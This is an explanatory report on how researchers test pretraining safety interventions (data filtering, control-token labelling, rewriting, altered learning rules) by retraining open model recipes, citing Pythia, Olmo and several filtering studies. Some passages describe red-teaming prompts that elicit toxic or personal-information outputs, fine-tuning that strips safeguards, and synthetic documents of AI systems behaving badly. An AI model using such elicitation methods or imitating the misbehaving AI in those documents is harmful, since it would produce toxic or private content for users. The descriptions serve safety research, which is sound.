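# Testing pretraining-stage safety interventions by retraining fully open model recipes

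## What does it mean to retrain an open model recipe?

Retraining an open model recipe means training a language model again from its published text, software and settings, with one kind of text removed, added or altered. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text its developers choose shapes what the model knows and how it tends to behave, so researchers can compare the original and retrained models to find out what one kind of text contributes. The finished model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would not be enough for this experiment on their own, because nobody can cleanly remove the effect of a set of documents from them.

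### The stages of training

Developers build a present-day model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the longest. Starting from random weights, the training software feeds a very large corpus through the network. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 is a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights (or parameters) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

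Midtraining is a short stage of base-model training that follows pretraining and uses selected, higher-quality text. For Olmo 3 it took 100 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the pretraining length, and combined the best of the pretraining text with maths and code problems, general-knowledge questions and examples of instruction following. Some researchers call this stage annealing, a word for gradually lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) treats annealing and midtraining as the same thing. Midtraining can also be longer. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), developers of leading coding models use hundreds of billions of tokens, many of them from long records of software agents at work. Some developers then add a stage of training on long documents so that the model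 can handle longer inputs. For Olmo 3 this stage took 50 billion tokens in the smaller model and 100 billion in the larger.

The result is the base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions in the same style, because a page that opens with a question could continue either way.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) describes three steps for an earlier model: supervised fine-tuning on sample instructions and replies, preference training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Pretraining and midtraining had already used over 90 per cent of the training budget. Yet *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes that most commercial developers still do their safety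 work in post-training. The experiments covered in this report do it earlier.

### What a recipe contains

A recipe is everything another team would need to rerun the training. Ettinger and colleagues published the full recipe for Olmo 3, which makes that release a convenient example.

| Part | What it settles | In Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Which documents are available | A pool of 9.3 trillion tokens: web pages, academic PDFs, code, scientific papers, maths pages, encyclopedias |
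| Mixture and order | How much of each source the model trains on, and when | 76 per cent web pages, 14 per cent academic PDFs, 7 per cent code; question-and-answer and chat data only after pretraining |
| Tokenizer | How software cuts text into tokens | Carried over from OLMo 2, with roots in an OpenAI tokenizer |
| Training code | How the computation runs | One public codebase for the base model, another for post-training |
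| Hyperparameters | Settings that the developers fix by hand | For the 7-billion model, a learning rate that climbs for 2,000 steps and then falls to a tenth of its peak |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved along the way | All intermediate copies, and the final one from each stage |
| Evaluations | The tests that guide and judge the work | A suite of 43 benchmark tasks, plus a few benchmarks held back until release |

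The mixture a model trains on can contain more or less of each source than the corpus does. The Olmo 3 pool holds 137 billion tokens of code, but the final mixture contains 409 billion, so the training software went over the code about three times. Web pages were cut from 8.1 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. To choose these shares, the team trained many tiny models on different blends and used their scores to predict which blend would do best. Removing or adding a topic afterwards disturbs that tuned balance.

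The corpus is also already heavily filtered. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed about 85 per cent of them with rules against spam, adult sites, very short pages and languages other than English, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. So the "unfiltered" comparison model in a safety experiment is unfiltered only with respect to the topic under study.

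Checkpoints let a researcher start partway through training. Ai2 built Olmicro, a suite of five small models announced in November 2026, largely for this purpose. The five models share a design and a training recipe, and a researcher can continue training from a saved checkpoint with a different recipe.

### Open weights and fully open recipes

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. For most well-known open-weight models, they are not. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no disclosure criteria. None of the 27 open-weight releases met either the criterion for replicable data or the one for access to training code. Of these 27, 23 disclosed the size of the training corpus, but only two gave a breakdown by language and none gave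 one by subject.

Open-weight releases can leave out details of the training data or earlier versions of the model. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and the proportion drawn from each. Islam and Zaman show that later Llama reports at one point described processing in more detail but never restored that breakdown. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model, without its base model, so outsiders have no copy of it from before post-training.

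Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement reserves the term "fully open" for models whose training data, code and weights are all public, and counts Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus alongside Ai2's own models. More fully open models have followed. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on AMD chips, lists the checkpoints from every major stage, the configurations, the data mixtures, the code and the evaluation protocols. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides an inventory of every training dataset with its version and licence.

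Even these releases have gaps. None of the 14 open-source releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion on language make-up, and only three met the one on subject make-up. All 14 met the data and code criteria, but this is partly by definition, since Islam and Zaman used access to data and code to sort the releases. The Olmo 3 training mixtures are reconstructions of what the software sampled during the real runs. Some of the open data also comes from closed processes. The commentary *Open and Shut* (2026) points out that Ai2 used Qwen to write some of the later-stage maths data for Olmo, although nobody outside Alibaba knows what text Qwen trained on.

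These gaps are less of a problem for a retraining experiment than they might seem. Researchers need the files more than a description of them, and a flaw in both models' data cannot by itself explain a difference between the models.

### Four kinds of intervention

A pretraining-stage intervention deliberately changes the training text, or the rule by which the model learns from it, before the base model is finished. Researchers have tried four kinds.

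Data filtering means leaving some text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model without knowledge related to biological weapons. Their software first searched each document for suspicious terms, which takes little compute. In the fuller version of the filter, they then used a small classifier to select which of the flagged documents to drop.

Labelling keeps the bad text in the training data but marks it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split each document into sentences (or lines, for computer code), scored each piece automatically, and put a control token before it, one for good pieces and another for bad. When generating text, they began with the good token so that the model would produce the sort of text that had followed it in training. They call this method conditional training. Sam and colleagues instead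 scattered a warning token at random through harmful documents. During generation, a search procedure drops any candidate continuation after which the warning token becomes likely.

**Rewriting or adding text.** Sam and colleagues also had another language model rewrite harmful pages, keeping the facts and explaining the danger. The model turned the most harmful pages into short dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and is refused. Such dialogues are called native refusal data when they are mixed into the pretraining corpus. Upsampling means adding extra documents of a chosen kind so that they make up a larger share of the corpus. For example, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules.

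**Changing how the model learns.** Ordinary pretraining maximises the log-probability of the text, $\sum_j \log \pi(x_j \mid x_{<j})$, where $\pi(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ is the probability the model gives token $x_j$ after the tokens before it. Korbak and colleagues tested several replacements for this objective. In unlikelihood training, a piece of text that scores at or below a threshold contributes $\alpha \sum_j \log\bigl(1 - \pi(x_j \mid x_{<j})\bigr)$ instead, so training lowers the probability of its tokens. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each piece's log-probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the piece's score and $\beta$ is a constant, so higher-scoring text counts for more.

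These categories overlap. Korbak and colleagues, for example, also write filtering as a learning rule, in which a document below the threshold counts for zero. In practice, a team can filter, label or rewrite documents by editing files, but a new learning rule requires changes to the training code.

### Matched models

Matched models are models trained the same way except for one deliberate change, so that researchers can attribute a difference between them to that change. Suppose a team has a public corpus of 100 billion tokens and wants to know what its documents on volcanoes contribute. It trains one model on the whole corpus. It trains the other without the volcano documents, say 1 billion tokens, continuing into a second pass over the remaining text until the total is again 100 billion. The design, tokenizer and settings stay the same. The team then gives both models the same two tests,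 one on volcanoes and one on general knowledge. If the second model does worse on volcanoes and equally well on general knowledge, the missing documents are the likely reason. If it does worse on both, the deletion also damaged something else.

O'Brien and colleagues did nearly this. Each of their models trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, and the filtered models repeated a small part of their data to reach that total. For one filter, they also replaced the removed midtraining data with documents that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Without a step like that, a filtered model might differ because it trained on less scientific text overall, rather than because it trained on less text about pathogens.

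If the total token count stays fixed across runs, using less of one kind of data means using more of the others. Li and colleagues instead kept the amount of clean web text the same in every run and raised the share of 4chan text from zero to 25 per cent, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. A loss of clean text therefore can't explain their results, but the models with more 4chan text also trained on more tokens. A team has to choose which of these two confounds to accept.

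Some differences between runs come from chance, because the starting weights are random, so Li and colleagues trained every configuration twice. Other differences come from the settings. Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size (how much text goes into each adjustment) separately for each learning rule, so they compared each rule at its best rather than under identical conditions. That seems fair, since a setting that suits one rule may work very badly for another, but the runs are less closely matched than in the volcano example.

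The tests can be run at several points. Sam and colleagues ran theirs on the base model, again after standard post-training, and again after benign fine-tuning (further training with no harmful aim) on school maths problems. The later tests matter because people mostly use post-trained models, and a base model's scores do not always carry over to them. For this reason, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* put every candidate through identical fine-tuning before comparing them.

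### The recipes behind the experiments

Researchers rarely copy a recipe whole. They tend to keep a published design and swap in another public corpus, which does no harm to the comparison so long as they train both sides of it themselves. The main experiments rest on four starting points:

- GPT-2-small on a subset of the Pile: Korbak and colleagues used the 124-million-parameter design of an early OpenAI model and a sample of a large public text collection, with Python files from GitHub for a task on code.
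- The Pythia architecture on DCLM: O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with the design of Pythia, a research suite from 2023, on a public corpus of web pages.
- SmolLM2 on FineWeb-Edu and other sources: Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with SmolLM2's published settings on educational web pages, programming questions, maths and synthetic text.
- OLMo: Li and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model from an earlier generation of Ai2's family on C4, a cleaned web corpus, and the 4chan posts.

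## Why were released weights not enough for these experiments?

All four teams trained their models from scratch, although they could have downloaded stronger ones for free. The comparison needs two models, and they could not have downloaded the second or made it from the first.

### One model and no partner

Suppose $D$ is the training corpus, $H$ the documents under study, and $R$ the text that fills the gap when $H$ is gone. Write $T(D, s)$ for the model that training produces from corpus $D$ and random starting weights $s$, and $m$ for the model's score on some test. The effect of leaving out $H$ is then

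$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[m(T((D \setminus H) \cup R,\ s))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[m(T(D, s))\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over many random starts. An open-weight release contains one $T(D, s)$. Researchers can test it as much as they like, which gives them a rough estimate of the second term. For the first term they need the corpus, a way of finding $H$ in it, and the training procedure $T$.

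Researchers might try to use another developer's model for comparison. Suppose one company filtered out weapons-related text and another did not, and the first company's model scores lower on questions about pathogens. The filter may be the reason, but the first model may also be smaller or have been trained on fewer scientific papers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) raised the same objection in *Pythia* to comparing models trained on two different datasets. They added that even the order of the training data may affect the result.

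If the corpus is undisclosed, nobody outside the company can say what "without $H$" would mean. A model that fails questions about pathogens may have had no such text to learn from, perhaps because its developer had already removed it, or it may have trained on plenty and retained little. Some experiments also need the exact training passages and their order. To study memorisation, Biderman and colleagues gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 word for word. They found memorised passages spread evenly through training, so a developer cannot prevent memorisation by moving a sensitive passage to the beginning or the end.

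Researchers can also try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, which is called unlearning. Some methods train the model to make the unwanted text less probable, while others try to locate the knowledge inside the network and alter the weights there. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) notes in its review of this work that people can often still elicit the supposedly lost knowledge, and that unlearning may damage other abilities. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) likewise describes unsafe patterns from pretraining as "hard to remove". Even if an unlearning method worked perfectly, researchers would have to confirm it by comparing the result with a model that never trained on the text, and they don't have that model.

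Restarting partway through training would take less computation than a full rerun, but it requires a checkpoint saved before training ended, and the weights in that checkpoint are not enough. The optimizer, the software that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages from earlier steps and uses them to size the next adjustment. To continue the original run faithfully, a researcher needs those averages (the optimizer state), the learning-rate schedule and the remaining data in its original order. Without them, further training amounts to a new stage with its own settings.

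### Rerunning the end of Pythia's training

The Pythia suite, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, was an early release with all of these parts. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. They saved 154 checkpoints per model and published software that reproduces the exact training batches in their original order. They also retrained the entire suite, partly because the learning rate had fallen to zero in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value in the others.

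One experiment tested how far a model's gender bias depends on the pronouns in its training text. For four model sizes (70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), the researchers took the deduplicated model's checkpoint and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, or 7 per cent of the run. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, left the rest of it unchanged, and resumed training. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried starting 63 billion tokens (21 per cent) before the end. They compared each retrained model with the original, which had trained on the unedited text.

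The team compared the models on two tests of bias. For WinoBias, they gave each model sentences that mention two occupations and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 is chance. The score fell at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to going against it. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. Bias fell at every size on this test too, most clearly in the larger models, which started out more biased. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a general test of text understanding, dropped little, if at all.

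Because so little else differed, the pronouns are a convincing explanation for the change, but it is less clear what the change means. Biderman and colleagues swapped pronouns only from masculine to feminine, so some of the WinoBias result may reflect a general lean towards feminine pronouns. A model that always answered "her" would look unbiased, because it would score about 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped jobs. It is harder to explain the 6.9-billion-parameter model's move past 0.5 that way. They also left open whether the CrowS-Pairs scores rose and fell during training because the models changed or because the test was unreliable.

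The edits also came late in training. The deduplicated Pile holds about 207 billion tokens and the training runs lasted about 300 billion, so the edited stretch fell within the second pass over the data, after the models had already trained on the same passages with their original pronouns. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the text near the end of training and can't show what a model would be like if it had never trained on the original text.

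Starting late in training made the experiment practical. A full run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model took 33,500 hours of A100 chip time, so the last 7 per cent would have taken about 2,300. With the final weights alone, the team could still have fine-tuned the finished model on text with swapped pronouns. But that model would have had extra training, so for a fair comparison they would have had to give the original the same amount of extra training on unedited text.

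### What researchers can do with weights alone

That last design is sound, and researchers run many experiments like it. They can fine-tune a released model to see what it gains or loses, compare unlearning methods, or test safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues observe that people can easily strip the usual post-training safeguards from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, sometimes by accident, and a team needs only the weights to demonstrate this.

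Researchers can also add documents late in training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether training on text about AI systems changes how a model behaves. Adding documents only during midtraining gave most of the benefit of their intervention, so a developer could apply it to an existing base model. This requires the base model's weights, some documents and enough computing power for a short training stage. It is awkward if the developer published only the post-trained assistant, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 32B, because the new documents would come after post-training instead of before it.

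These experiments all start with everything the model has already learned, so they can show only the effect of adding text. Measuring the effect of text the model has already trained on requires going back to a point before it trained on that text.

### Retraining on private recipes

A team needs a recipe it can rerun, but the recipe doesn't have to be public. AI companies run retraining experiments with their own data and code. Chen and colleagues describe one such experiment at Anthropic, where they wanted to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data.

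Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples to score each document for harmfulness, and dropped every document above a threshold. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents for both. They started from a larger pool so they could replace the removed documents with fresh ones, whereas O'Brien and colleagues repeated text to make up the total.

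They tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. At the threshold they selected, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent and the filtered one 30.8 per cent, each with an error of 0.4 points. They report this as a 33 per cent reduction, because

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

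so the filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The difference is well outside the error, but it is less than three points, and the unfiltered model had only 8.7 points to lose in the first place. General knowledge, natural science, code and prose showed no significant drop. The maths results were noisier, with some thresholds helping and others hurting.

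Training models on the filtered data also revealed a problem that tests of the filter alone would have missed. On a set of artificial documents, the best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what counts as harmful. Its F1 score was 0.96, against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried using written instructions as a second step after the small model. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because real web pages differ from the artificial documents.

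Outsiders can follow this reasoning and test other models on the same public questions, but they can't examine the corpus or the documents that the filter removed, and they know the size of the models only as "medium". They also can't fine-tune the pair to see whether the missing knowledge comes back, which Chen and colleagues left to future work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so anyone can run that test on them.

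Anthropic disclosed more than most developers. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that some developers reported filtering for safety, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but none explained how they filtered, how much they removed or what difference it made. The researchers attributed this secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

A more recent example is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, released in November 2026 and pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report describes the quality filters in detail. After removing near-duplicates from the English-language and technical web pages, the developers applied rules that cut 63 per cent of the remaining tokens, then classifiers that cut half of what was left. The report covers safety filtering in one paragraph. The developers removed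 "not safe for work" material, redacted sensitive personal information and left filters for individual harms for later. They don't report the share removed or compare the model with an unfiltered one.

Reflection AI has the means to make such a comparison. It tested every change to its data mixture or settings on a "ladder" of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (Beam uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token). The team trained baseline models at each size and fitted a curve, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, that predicts the loss $L$, a measure of prediction error, from the amount of computing $C$. Then they trained models with the change and calculated how much computing the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. They looked for a difference of at least 5 per cent, because smaller ones could be chance. The models are matched, so a developer could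 use the same ladder to measure how a safety filter affects knowledge of pathogens. If Reflection AI has done this, it has not published the result.

People who download Beam can measure its knowledge of biological weapons, and Reflection AI did this itself, comparing Beam with twelve other open models. That comparison helps in deciding whether Beam adds to the danger from models already available, but it can't show what the filter contributed, because the twelve models differ from Beam in almost every other respect.

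### What other teams reused

Public recipes let other teams check an experiment and can also reduce the training needed for the next one. For their study of text about AI, Tice and colleagues needed four matched models of 6.9 billion parameters, including a baseline trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained such a model as the comparison for their biology filter. Tice and colleagues put that checkpoint through their own midtraining and trained the other three models from scratch on the same public web corpus.

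Each full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so borrowing the checkpoint saved most of one run. The checkpoint was useful because it came from the end of pretraining. If O'Brien and colleagues had released only the finished model, it would already have gone through a different midtraining mixture, and the comparison would have been much less clean. The match still isn't exact, because the two models with added documents trained on 5 billion extra tokens in pretraining, on top of the 500 billion that all four received. The borrowed checkpoint also comes from a single run, so any chance quirk in it is now in the baseline of both studies.

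Tice and colleagues used several language models, including two from Ai2's Olmo family, to generate almost 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, in which an AI system faces a difficult choice and behaves well or badly. They published the documents, and a team at OpenAI used some of them in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The team started from a private pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which the AI behaves well and another on 230,000 in which it behaves badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three copies then went through the same reasoning training.

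OpenAI found weaker effects than Tice and colleagues had. Outsiders can read every document that OpenAI used, but they can't inspect the model that trained on them. They could repeat the design with a public base model, because the design adds documents late in training. If Tice and colleagues had kept their documents private, OpenAI would have had to write its own, and a weaker result might then have come from the documents instead of the model.

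Sam and colleagues also reused the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues that Maini and colleagues had made for their SafeLM models. They could therefore study timing by holding the data fixed and changing only when it first appeared in pretraining.

So far, the files have mostly been reused by people who know one another, so it is less clear how well strangers would manage with them. All five researchers on the timing study had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, so they were reusing their own data. Kyle O'Brien is an author of both the biology study and the AI-documents study. Tomek Korbak, who led OpenAI's study, is a co-author of the biology study and led the earlier work on labelling text with control tokens. OpenAI's use of the documents is the best evidence of reuse across organisations, because the company had no part in writing them.

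Cost is the other obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues hope that "falling GPU prices and improved tooling" will bring more outside researchers into pretraining, and the available figures partly support this. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took 33,500 GPU-hours to train on 300 billion tokens in 2023. Tice and colleagues trained a model of the same size on 550 billion tokens in about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three times as many tokens per GPU-hour, on newer chips. Even at that rate, a team with no existing checkpoint to start from would need about 80,000 GPU-hours to train four matched models, and more to repeat runs and measure how much the results vary by chance.

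## What happens when good and bad text are labelled during pretraining?

Korbak and colleagues reduced the compute needed for retraining by using models with only 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Each run used 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for that size under published scaling laws. The small scale let them compare six learning rules on three tasks, pretraining every model from scratch.

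A model trained on ordinary web text learns to write insults because the web contains them. Developers can delete the offending documents, but a strict filter can remove most of the data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), dropping documents with a toxicity score above 0.2 left 85 per cent of the C4 web corpus, while a limit of 0.05 left 22 per cent. Korbak and colleagues looked for a way to keep the text without getting a model that imitates the worst of it.

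### Scoring sentences and lines

They wanted models that avoid offensive text, models that avoid revealing personal information, and models that write Python in the style of PEP8, the language's official style guide. For each task, existing software gave every piece of training text a score $R$, where higher is better:

- Toxicity: $R$ is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, according to a classifier called Detoxify.
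- Personal information: $R$ is minus the number of names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character, as counted by a detector called Scrubadub.
- Python style: $R$ is minus the number of PEP8 violations per character in a line of code, as counted by a style checker.

The human preferences in the paper's title are used only indirectly, for example through the human-rated comments that Detoxify was trained on. Korbak and colleagues scored sentences instead of whole documents because those comments are short.

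### Six learning rules

Suppose a document consists of segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$ (sentences or lines). Each rule adjusts the weights to make one of these quantities as large as possible:

- Ordinary training: the log-probability of the text.
- Filtering: the same, but only for documents whose average score is above a threshold $t$.
- Conditional training: $\log \pi(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$, where $c^i$ is the good control token if $R(x^i) \ge t$ and the bad one otherwise.
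- Unlikelihood: the log-probability of the good segments, plus a term that grows as the tokens of the bad segments become less probable.
- Reward-weighted regression: the log-probability of each segment times $e^{R(x^i)/\beta}$, added up over the document.
- Advantage-weighted regression: $\alpha \sum_{i,j} e^{(R(x^i) - V^i_j)/\beta}\, \ell^i_j - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \bigl(V^i_j - R(x^i)\bigr)^2$. Here $\ell^i_j$ is the log-probability of token $j$ in segment $i$, and $V^i_j$ is the model's own running estimate of the score, so a segment counts for more if it scores better than the model predicted.

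A short news item with one offensive sentence shows how the first three differ. The toxicity scores are invented, but the thresholds are those Korbak and colleagues used.

| Sentence | Toxicity | Ordinary training | Filtering | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the new bridge on Tuesday. | 0.0002 | Model trains on it | Software drops it | Model trains on it after the good label |
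| Anyone who voted against it is a worthless idiot. | 0.9 | Model trains on it | Software drops it | Model trains on it after the bad label |
| Building work starts in March. | 0.0002 | Model trains on it | Software drops it | Model trains on it after the good label |

When a document has two harmless sentences of news followed by an insult, ordinary training teaches the model that a news item can turn into an insult. Filtering removes the whole document, including the harmless sentences, because its average toxicity of about 0.3 exceeds the limit of 0.00078. Training then repeats the remaining documents to make up the lost tokens.

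In conditional training, the model learns to predict all three sentences, but the insult always follows the bad label. When generating text after the good label, Korbak and colleagues also kept the model from producing the bad label by setting its probability to zero. A sentence got the bad label if Detoxify gave it more than a 0.00056 probability of being toxic, so the bad category must have included plenty of sentences that few readers would mind.

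Earlier researchers had usually labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better. They also left a random 1 per cent of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability, probably because it practised on some unlabelled text, and barely worsened the toxicity score.

### Results on the three tasks

To measure toxicity, the team generated 4,096 short texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with Detoxify. The average score was 0.0141 for ordinary training and 0.0011 for conditional training, about a thirteenfold reduction. The ordinary model's average was already low because most of its text was harmless. Conditional training also reduced toxicity among the worst samples, which matter more in practice.

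They measured general ability by how far a model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. For $N = 4{,}096$ texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ written by GPT-3, they calculated

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{\pi(x_n)}$$

which is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. A smaller value means that the small model gives GPT-3's texts nearly as much probability as GPT-3 does. The measure somewhat favours ordinary training, because GPT-3 learned that way too.

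Of the training rules that used feedback, only conditional training was never beaten by another on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. Filtering also performed well and produced the cleanest Python, but it reduced general ability the most on the personal information and Python tasks. Unlikelihood training cut toxicity sharply but did little to reduce personal information.

The two regression rules improved the scores only slightly and still reduced the models' ability. The formula for reward-weighted regression may partly explain this. The team used $\beta = 1$ for toxicity, so the insult in the table would have a weight of $e^{-0.9} \approx 0.41$, and the model would still learn to imitate it, only less strongly.

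Conditional training came closest to ordinary training, or slightly beat it, on other tests such as predicting the last word of a passage and, after fine-tuning, a set of text-classification tasks. The exception was HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working Python functions. Conditional training fell behind there, and only filtering matched the ordinary model when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The conditionally trained models also used a somewhat narrower vocabulary.

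The researchers also ran a harder test, using prompts chosen to draw out bad responses. They started with a pool of prompts and scored each by how bad the model's responses were. They picked four, favouring those that drew the worst responses, and showed them to InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, which wrote 20 similar ones. They did this for ten rounds, and repeated the whole process ten times for each model and task. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained model's average score on toxicity and personal information was still up to ten times better than the ordinary model's. But all the models' scores were still getting worse, with no clear sign of levelling off.

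Results for the strongest individual prompts are more mixed. For toxicity, the most effective prompt listed for the ordinary model had an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. But for personal information, the most effective prompt against the conditionally trained model, a list of email addresses, produced responses with about one personal item every 17 characters, compared with one every 28 characters in the ordinary model's worst case. The labels made such failures rarer on average but did not limit how severe they could be.

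### Labelling from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues compared labelling throughout pretraining with correcting the model late in training. They took checkpoints of the ordinary model from 50 and 90 per cent of the way through training, then trained them with the feedback rules for the remaining 1.6 billion and 330 million tokens, respectively. They used the same text in the same order as in the full runs.

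Labelling text throughout pretraining gave the best scores on all three tasks. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 items per character, compared with 0.0018 with labels for only the last half of training and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. In the adversarial test on this task, the fully labelled model took ten rounds of prompts to score as badly as the late-labelled model did after one.

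Two details weaken the comparison. The model that started late had to learn two new tokens, and its performance dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens after they appeared. That is nearly a third of the shorter run, so introducing the labels may itself have caused some of the gap. The team also left out reinforcement learning, which developers often use for this purpose, because their own attempts at it were not competitive. The experiment therefore shows that early labelling beats late labelling, at least in very small models, but leaves open whether it beats good post-training.

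### Why a model can learn from bad text without copying it

An ordinary language model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. After reading the text so far, the model in effect gives some probability $w$ to the source being Wikipedia. The probability of the next token is then a blend,

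$$w\,\pi_{\text{Wikipedia}} + (1 - w)\,\pi_{\text{Reddit}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{Wikipedia}}$ and $\pi_{\text{Reddit}}$ are the probabilities the token would have if the source were known. The weight $w$ depends on the preceding text, so whoever writes the prompt controls it. A few Reddit-like sentences can move the model towards Reddit-like output. A label names the source directly, and the guess drops out.

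The model still trains on the bad sentences, so it can learn vocabulary, facts and grammar from them, which filtering would prevent. It also learns to recognise them, since it has to predict the labels as well as the text. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the model as imitating internet text conditioned on the text's scores.

In Korbak and colleagues' version, the label is a token in the same sequence as the rest of the text. Under attack, the model received the good label followed by an offensive prompt, a combination that almost never appeared in its training text, so it is unsurprising that the label became less effective.

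At least some of the performance that models lose through filtering may be lost because they train on less text, which a developer with a large corpus can avoid. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested models at NVIDIA on recognising offensive language. Performance fell by 8 per cent when they removed toxic documents, but rose by 2.5 per cent, slightly more than with labelling, when they replaced toxic passages with clean text.

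### Labels on larger models

Prabhumoye and colleagues' main experiment tested labelling on models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and later on one of 8.3 billion. They split the corpus into 2,000-token passages and scored each with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. About 4 per cent scored 0.5 or more. One labelling method put the rounded score in front of the passage as text, such as "toxicity: 0.1". The other used a plain sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The researchers labelled most of the clearly toxic passages and many of the clearly harmless ones, and left the rest unlabelled.

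They then gave the models about 100,000 opening phrases from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test, generated 25 continuations of each, and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. On average across the smaller models, filtering with replacement reduced this share by 17 per cent, and the plain-sentence labels reduced it by 61 per cent. For the 8.3-billion-parameter model, the reductions were about 20 and 70 per cent. Labelling therefore kept its advantage over filtering at nearly 70 times the size of Korbak and colleagues' models. Fine-grained labels did much worse than rounded ones, perhaps because each exact score appeared too rarely for the model to learn what it meant.

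Li and colleagues later compared their own method with both kinds of label on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, the plain-sentence labels lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 41.4 to 19.0 on a scale of 100. On RealToxicityPrompts they lowered it only from 31.2 to 30.1. They also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. These results show that the benefit can depend heavily on the test, though they are not a failed replication, because Li and colleagues used a different measure of toxicity and a different corpus.

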